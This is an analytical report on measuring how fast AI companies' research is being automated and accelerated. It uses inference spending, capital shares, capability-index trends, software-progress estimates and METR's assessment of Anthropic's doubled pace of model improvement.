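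Anthropic has tested a small part of that judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64%.

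The test makes Claude look better than it is, because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore be useful as a second opinion well before it was good enough to direct the work alone. A decision record would show that kind of help, but the junior-researcher question would not.

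## Compute, spending and headcount as signs of automation

Every company already keeps accounts, whereas surveys and time logs require collecting new data. Researchers who hand work to AI agents use internal inference, the compute used to run a company's models for its own staff and agents. If agents take over much of the research, the company should spend a larger share of its research budget on compute and a smaller share on people.

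Two ratios capture this:

internal inference share = internal inference for research / all compute used for research

capital share = spending on compute for research / all research spending, including salaries

Chan and colleagues think companies could easily report the capital share, because their accounts already separate salaries from computing costs. Tracking what they use the compute for takes more work, because someone has to classify the jobs running on each cluster.

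The table shows three ways a hypothetical company's annual research budget could rise from $4 billion to $5 billion (amounts in billions of dollars).

| What changed | Staff | Experiments and training | Internal inference | Capital share | Internal inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 75% | 3% |
| Agents do more of the work | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 80% | 28% |
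| Training runs get bigger | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 80% | 3% |
| Compute costs a third more | 1.0 | 3.87 | 0.13 | 80% | 3% |

The capital share rises to 80% in all three cases, but AI has taken on more work in only one of them. Only the internal inference share distinguishes that case from the others. The price rise may already be happening, as Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that compute prices might be trending upwards.

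AI development also had a high capital share before agents did much of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing AI models. In research generally, salaries and other labour costs make up around 70% of spending, according to US government data cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Changes in AI's capital share are therefore more informative than its level.

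The internal inference share is hard to define. Toner and colleagues describe companies using language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, tasks that once required human judgement. A company could reasonably count that compute as training, even though it replaces human work just as a coding agent does.

### Turning a bill into AI workers

OpenAI has published the most direct figures on the compute that research agents use. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its July announcement of that model family, reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. It does not give the share itself. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.3% to 30%.

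Over the same period, token use by agents inside the company rose only about 22-fold. Part of the gap probably arose because researchers' use of agents grew faster than other staff's. Researchers may also have moved to larger models that need more compute per token.

OpenAI reported in September that, by mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, valued at the API prices outside customers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

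To convert $600 a day into a number of AI workers, one has to assume a cost per token, a number of tokens per hour of work and a quality:

AI workers = (daily spending / cost per token) / (tokens per hour of work × 8) × quality

Suppose the agents run on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI charges $30 per million tokens the model writes and $0.50 per million it rereads from a cache of text it has already processed. If an agent rereads 20 tokens for every one it writes, each million written tokens cost $40, and $600 buys 15 million. If the agent writes 250,000 tokens to do an hour of a person's work, 15 million tokens cover 60 hours, or seven and a half working days. If an hour of this work is on average half as useful as an hour of a colleague's, the median researcher has the equivalent of 3.8 AI workers.

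The prices are real, but the other inputs are only illustrative. Changing one at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption changed | AI workers per median researcher |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| 50,000 tokens per hour of work | 19 |
| 1 million tokens per hour of work | 0.9 |
| No discount for rereading text | 1.2 |
| Work one-tenth as useful as a person's | 0.8 |
| Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, with the same number and usefulness of tokens | 19 |

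This makes claims about AI workforces hard to test. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. Under the original assumptions, a lab with 3,000 researchers who each used $600 of inference a day would already have about 11,000 AI workers. If an hour of work took 50,000 tokens, the lab would have 56,000 with the same amount of inference.

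The number of AI workers that a given amount of compute can support also changes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The same compute could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so AI labour could rise substantially even if the share of compute used for internal inference stayed constant.

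A single number for quality is the weakest part of the calculation, because agents are not half as good as people at every task. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that helps to optimize an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot is useful for the low-hanging fruit, but adding more robots does not help with apples that none of them can reach. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a formal model, where better technology both increases the AI research done per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Spending on inference is evidence of how much AI labour a company uses, but not of how many tasks still need a person.

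### What outsiders have pieced together

Outsiders know much more about how AI companies divide compute between research and customers than about how they use it within research. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI split its 2024 cloud computing bill. It took the totals from press reports and estimated the cost of the final training run for each model released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. It attributed the rest of the research compute to other research and experiments.

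AIgazine reports an estimate that OpenAI spent about $7 billion, including $2 billion on serving customers and about $0.5 billion on final training runs. The remaining $4.5 billion paid for basic research, trial runs and unreleased models. Epoch AI later applied the same method to the disclosed accounts of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the ratios as similar.

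A newer Epoch AI publication, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, whereas research had taken roughly 70% of compute spending the year before. OpenAI's spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Research's share fell because the number of customers grew even faster, which is a good reason not to judge automation by research's share of all compute.

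None of these estimates separates internal inference from other research compute. Cunningham and colleagues write "No data available" for inference's share of research spending.

OpenAI's dollar figures allow a rough guess at the share of its research compute that goes to internal inference. If half of its researchers use at least $600 of inference a day and a tenth use at least $7,000, the average is at least $940. For 3,000 researchers working 250 days a year, that comes to about $0.7 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so if half of that goes to research, internal inference would be around 3% of research compute. The share could be several times higher if the heaviest users spend far more than $7,000 a day, or lower because OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its API prices. Even so, agents probably use much less compute than experiments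 do.

Securities filings have added large spending totals but little detail about research. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, describes a reported contract, revealed by SpaceX's filing, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for compute. That is $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic's estimated total spending in 2025, but the contract price does not show how much of the compute goes to research.

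Epoch AI also used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. It could not determine how much of the remaining $2.9 billion went on staff. The capital share would be 59% if all of that remainder went on research, and is probably higher. A range of 59% to nearly 100% is too wide to show a trend.

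Totals can also hide large changes in what a company is researching. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing capacity assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The restriction would have been hard to notice from the total for that work alone.

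### Whether compute can replace people

A shortage of compute for experiments could keep a company's research from speeding up much, even if the company buys much more AI labour. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as the use of agents rose, but its supply of compute had also grown significantly. Its figures therefore cannot separate the effect of agents from the effect of compute. The same problem underlies the dispute over how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from compute.

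Kwa's σ, the elasticity of substitution, can also describe how well research labour, human or AI, replaces experiment compute. The table assumes that labour and compute start out equally important and that compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
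| 0 | No change | No change |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is below 1, adding labour alone cannot raise research effort above a certain ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If compute and labour are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

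A second version of the economic model gave almost the opposite result. Researchers may need larger experiments as AI models grow, so Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. Those experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, are therefore compatible with both the top and bottom rows of the table.

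The second version seems closer to how labs work, but its data are worse. Companies do not publish their experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

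Epoch AI's split for the same year implies about nine dollars spent on experiments for every dollar spent on final training, mainly because it counts trial runs and unreleased models as experiments. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a ratio that changed as models grew could distort both estimates.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. The best test would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but it would be expensive, so they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. However, answers about doubling one input would barely distinguish the main possibilities. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort 1.33 times if σ is 0.5 and 1.47 times if it is 2.58, and few managers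 could judge such a small difference. A question about ten times the labour would distinguish the possibilities better, but no manager has experience of that.

### How large the inference bill would need to be

Budgets could also help to show whether progress is becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues derive this condition:

return to research × gain in research from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

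The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research inputs. The paper sets it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. It measures AI capability in points on Epoch AI's capabilities index and estimates the last term at 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

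They estimate that each point has been adding at most about 9% to productivity. They get this by spreading the fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's staff survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the survey were right, the average gain per point would be below the threshold, although they think it is rising.

The inputs are uncertain enough to reverse this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. At tenfold, the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But if the true productivity gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. In a July note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose". They do not find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

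A standard result in economics is that when a company divides its money between inputs as efficiently as possible, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. A company can increase its AI labour by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues consider out of date imply that an extra point on the index has the same effect as running about 15% to 30% more copies. Even at 30%, each point would add 15% to research productivity only if inference made up about half of all research spending.

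By the same reasoning, a gain of 9% per point would require inference to be at least 29% of research spending, far above the rough guess of 3% of research compute at OpenAI. Perhaps the survey greatly overstated the gain, or an extra dollar of inference is worth much more than an extra dollar spent elsewhere. The second explanation is plausible because a company whose inference share grows 100-fold in six months has clearly not settled on the right amount. A published inference share would considerably narrow the range of possible explanations.

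### Why headcount misleads

A fall in the number of researchers a company employs may be a late sign of automation, because the number could rise until AI can do almost everything. Suppose a project takes ten hours of a researcher's time and agents take over nine of them. One researcher can then complete ten projects in the ten hours that one used to take, so the company has more reason to hire if it has enough compute and good ideas. Once agents can do the last hour too, another researcher adds very little.

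Chan and colleagues warn that removing the final bottleneck could dramatically accelerate progress while barely changing the measures of automation. For example, the extent of automation might rise only from 90% to 100%. Headcount could be even more misleading, since it might still be growing just before the bottleneck is removed. Higher pay for the remaining human work could also hold down the capital share.

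Total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues. These figures include salespeople and others who do no research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If OpenAI's staff grew at the typical rate, its compute per employee rose by a third or more each year, and most of that increase came before agents were doing much of the research.

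Easy access to money can increase both compute and headcount, because a company that can raise billions buys chips and hires people whether or not its agents are any good. An August case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at leading companies. If money became scarce, layoffs made only to cut costs could look like automation.

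Headcount would be more useful if companies counted researchers separately from product staff and broke the figures down by team and seniority. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how widely researchers' performance varies, because powerful tools may greatly increase the output of those who use them best. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile uses almost 12 times as much inference as the median researcher, although inference use doesn't measure the quality of the research.

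Smaller changes inside a company may appear well before staff numbers change. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents became good at this work, and one team stopped the sessions to spend the time improving other systems.

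## The pace of model improvement seen from outside

If AI contributes meaningfully to AI research, models should improve faster than they used to. Outsiders can look for this speedup by testing the models that companies release. Budgets, code counts and staff surveys mostly describe the inputs to research rather than its results.

The main weakness of this approach is that models can also improve faster for other reasons. A company may have bought more training compute, found better data or copied a rival's methods, and one that has fallen behind can improve quickly for a while by catching up. As METR (2026) points out, attributing progress to automated research also requires an estimate of what everything else contributed. A steady pace is ambiguous too, because new ideas may be getting harder to find while AI's help makes up the difference.

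### One score from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend, so Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has one ability score, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 3, a model half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 82%, and a model half a unit below it should score 18%. With a steeper slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrower range of ability.

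A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the observed results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link the tests they took. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI's public version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One original unit equals about 24 points on the public scale.

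A single number hides differences between models. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall ability and worse on one that used images. The size of a point also depends on the assumed curve, so when scores rise twice as fast, useful ability may not be growing twice as fast.

### Testing for a change of pace

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit two connected straight lines to the best models' scores over time, and estimate from the data where the lines should meet. They count an acceleration as detected if the later line is more than twice as steep as the earlier one.

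In simulations with realistic noise, this test detected a real doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If an observer initially thought there was a 20% chance that the pace had doubled, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 40%, even if the test never missed a real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the test as a prompt for further investigation.

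On real data up to late 2025, the test dated the change to April 2024. The best scores rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 16 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95, which was just too low to count as a detection.

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, which linked the faster pace to reasoning models, used a different test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking how well each predicted the following six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall, but several curves that keep getting steeper also did well. The data were not enough to determine whether progress had moved to a new steady pace or was still accelerating, which is the more important question for anyone worried about a self-sustaining process.

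The three measures that sped up also focused heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure gave models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. Companies had not focused on training models for those conditions, so the acceleration may have been narrower than the index suggests.

### Whether Mythos changed the trend

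Claude Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6, but on Anthropic's own version of the index it appeared to represent about six months of progress. Todd considered four explanations. The result might be a fluke or a case of catching up. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Models might have learned general planning skills that would keep speeding up progress on long tasks. AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace of progress.

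Todd thought the explanations that did not involve a lasting change were more plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large, and a company cannot repeat such a jump every two months. He also cited Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made the researchers about 1.6 times as productive. That would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

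The public index supports the idea that Anthropic was catching up. Between August 2025 and April 2026, every model that set a record on it came from OpenAI or Google, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June with 162.5 points, less than one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The best score had risen by 12.5 points in the ten months since GPT-5, or about 15 a year, so the field as a whole was still on its post-2024 trend.

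That changed in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as higher than the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra would have predicted. If the best score had kept rising by 15 points a year after Fable 5, it would have reached about 169 by then. The extra five points equal about four months of progress at that pace.

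The pace between the two Fable models was about 27 points a year, but this estimate is sensitive to errors in the scores. Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about three points. If its true score was three points higher and Fable 5.2's was three points lower, the pace was about 13 points a year, with no acceleration. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that Epoch AI adopted for the index in 2026, so scores published at different times may not be fully comparable. On its own, Mythos looks mostly like a large model from a company that was catching up. The autumn releases are better evidence of a lasting change, but they do not show what caused it.

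Todd's favourite "benchmark" is revenue, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for a model that only does well on tests. He estimates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But growth in combined revenue can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. If two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, because the faster-growing one makes up more of the total.

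### Software progress at a fixed score

Ability scores can also help to separate better methods from bigger training runs. Epoch AI defines software progress by how much less training compute a model needs to reach the same level of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate it with this equation, where ln is the natural logarithm:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that differed in size but used the same training recipe. For any two models, the equation then gives:

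software progress = e^(gain in ability / k) / growth in training compute

Suppose a company trained last year's model with 5 × 10^25 operations and this year's with 2 × 10^26. The new model scores 10 points higher, or 0.42 in the original units. Ho and colleagues estimate k at 0.168, so the old methods would have needed about 12 times as much compute (e^(0.42/0.168)) to achieve that gain. The company used four times as much, so its methods became about three times as efficient.

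Ho and colleagues found that b rose by about 0.3 a year among the best models, which implies about sixfold software progress a year. The estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Using k from the Llama 2 family gives fourfold progress a year, while using k from the Llama 3.1 family gives twentyfold. The full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

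The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that is twice as efficient as its predecessor in a tiny training run but 1,000 times as efficient in a very large one. A company that adopted such an algorithm years ago would appear to make software progress whenever it bought more chips, even if its researchers had discovered nothing new.

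### Kaplan's correction

These estimates also depend on how much compute went into each model, which companies rarely disclose. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

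If outsiders overestimate a new model's compute, they attribute too much of its improvement to the size of the training run and too little to better methods. The bias in the trend depends on whether they made the same mistake about older models. The table applies different errors to the example above, in which the outside estimates were 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

| Which estimates were four times too high | True growth in compute | True software progress |
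|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 times | 3 times |
| Only the new model's | None | 12 times |
| Both | 4 times | 3 times |
| Only the old model's | 16 times | 0.8 times |

Kaplan's clearest figures concern 2026 models. If outsiders' errors have grown over time, outsiders have been underestimating recent software progress, which would fit his view that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. If the errors have always been about the same size, correcting them would hardly change the estimated rate of progress.

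A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that because of the word "most", the statement would still be true if the Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10^26 operations. If Mythos did, a large training run remains a good explanation for its jump; if not, better methods must have contributed more than many outsiders assumed.

Even fast software progress would not show that AI was doing the research. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The equation counts only the compute used to train the model. A company that spent heavily on experiments and better data could get a stronger model with the same training compute, and the entire gain would count as software progress.

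### Pretraining loss

Kaplan's article also included Anthropic's pretraining loss, after OpenAI had released its figures in November. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

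Abilities have not accelerated nearly as much. Loss cannot measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress between 2023 and 2025. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives these figures from Kaplan's comparison.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
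| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is much less capable than o3. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The recent fall may therefore partly reflect renewed attention to pretraining. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test text.

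### Humans and agents in a public race

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Because the target and hardware stay the same, almost all of the gain comes from better software. Some of the ideas have also proved useful in much larger models. The Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were later trained with versions of Muon, a method from the speedrun for updating a model during training.

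In April, METR (2026) analysed the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. AI agents shared credit with people for four of the records. METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate, although one agent found a setting that the software had been silently ignoring and people had missed for months.

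Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about 21-fold of the whole speedup, and the agents' records resembled a typical sample of recent human ones, so the history does not show that agents are worse than people at finding deep ideas. It also leaves out failed attempts, the compute each agent used and how much direction each received. The models' training data may have included relevant ideas, and a trick that helps a tiny model may not help a large one.

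The Decoder reports a later METR estimate that each 1% speedup had taken people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. By then the total speedup was 33-fold, equivalent to about 350 successive 1% gains, or some 5,600 hours at 16 hours each. That is nearly three years of full-time work for one person. A company could run enough agents to match those hours in a few days. Yet AI had set few records by spring, which suggests either that few people had tried this on a large scale or that extra agent hours were worth much less than human ones.

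### Discovery rates in three fields

METR's *Q* (August 2026) surveyed public records for changes in the pace of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Counting all discoveries avoids having to decide how much credit AI deserves for each one. The clearest acceleration was in reports of security flaws.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Marked as involving AI |
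|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by late June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by early August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by early August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by mid-August | 26 |

The rise in reported security flaws may overstate the rise in important discoveries, because reports of minor flaws have grown faster than reports of serious ones, and the number of flaws that attackers exploit has risen much less than the total. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

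METR found a smaller acceleration in mathematics and considered it harder to measure. Submissions in combinatorics to a major preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. These lists are short, and people solve so few of the problems in a normal year that a change of pace is hard to detect.

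METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the field closest to AI research. It examined seven long-running series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware and the speed of a commercial optimization program. METR calls the lack of acceleration something of a puzzle, because researchers reported in January that a simple AI method had improved on the best known results for all five optimization problems they tried.

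One possible explanation is that people have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws. Another is secrecy, since software makers usually have to tell users about a flaw when they fix it, whereas an AI company gains an advantage by keeping a better training method to itself. Companies occasionally describe such gains. OpenAI, for example, says work by GPT-5.6 Sol made its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently. Anthropic has also limited how far Fable 5 will help outsiders with frontier model development, so public contributors may not have the same help as the company's own researchers. The flat public trend in algorithms is therefore only weak evidence that progress inside the companies is flat.

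### Models that outsiders cannot test

Outsiders can score a model only after its release, and by then the company may have been using it in research for months. A model that a company never releases does not appear in the public index, even if the company used it to build models that do.

Kaplan's article provides rare data on how far Anthropic's public models lag behind its internal ones. 机器之心 reports that an internal model from September scored 181.8 on the company's index, while Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 179.4. By November the best internal model had reached 186.3. At the pace of Anthropic's releases between June and November, the company would take three to four months to release a model that good.

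A constant delay would make outsiders notice an acceleration late but would not change its apparent size, whereas a changing delay distorts the pace they see. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 15 points a year. If the company shortens its delay from six months to two over one year, outsiders see 16 months of progress in 12, or 20 points. If it lengthens the delay from two months to six, they see only eight months of progress, or 10 points.

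Anthropic's pretraining loss shows how much the choice of models can matter. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the loss fell by about 0.02 a year. It kept falling at about that rate up to Fable 5.2, which suggests no acceleration among released models. When measured up to the best internal model in November instead of Fable 5.2, it fell about twice as fast. According to Globaia, unreleased models are also the main reason METR, which had inside access, found a larger acceleration at Anthropic than the company reported in its own system card.

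Deliberate pauses could soon make the public trend harder to interpret. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Kaplan also supports waiting some days before using a new internal model for capabilities research. If Anthropic's releases slow in 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell whether its research has reached a bottleneck unless they know how long it paused.

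## An outside assessment from inside one company: METR at Anthropic

An acceleration shows up late in released models, and a company can distort the trend by changing how long it holds models back. An assessor working inside the company has access to unreleased models' scores, compute records and researchers. METR carried out an assessment of this kind at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and published it a week later.

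### Eleven weeks with the company's data

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project took METR the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to the METR summary that Mowshowitz quotes, they also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

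METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it analysed Anthropic's own scores instead of testing the models itself. But METR knew when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticizes a company's redactions, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism.

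Mowshowitz reports that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These expectations are mildly reassuring, since they make it unlikely that METR found a doubling just because it was looking for one.

### How much faster

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also gave several other figures, each accounting for a different kind of uncertainty.

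| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Errors in each model's score |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times | How the difficulty of tasks is distributed |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Which models to include |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

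The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of models or the scale of the index.

The scale matters because ability has no natural unit. Suppose a company's models master 10 new tasks in one year and 20 in the next. If the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, the pace has doubled. But if the 20 later tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in ability could be enough to master them all, and the pace may hardly have changed. Brinsa reports that METR tried different assumptions about the spacing and found that most fitted the data about equally well. The data therefore give little reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.1, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain. As Anthropic's benchmarks saturate, fewer hard tasks remain that could settle the question.

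METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the trend in its own models is the better guide.

The comparison period could also be misleading. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make its later pace look faster by comparison. If the company's normal pace was a quarter higher than its pace in that period, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.5.

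According to Mowshowitz, access to unreleased models raised the estimate only slightly, from about 1.7 to 1.9. It was more useful for judging whether Anthropic's rate of improvement had changed for good. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its old rate. The later internal models fitted a lasting change in the rate better. An outsider would have had to wait for that evidence until Anthropic released models of similar strength.

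METR drew on evidence beyond the index to reach its overall judgement of "about twice", which most of the team agreed with. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. METR was unsure how far the gains extend to other work.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of all the research. If the pace doubled, AI added about 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the company would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace rose to 1.3 times the old pace, AI added about a quarter of the old pace. If it tripled, AI added about 1.6 times the old pace.

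METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI had become the main one by October 2026. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

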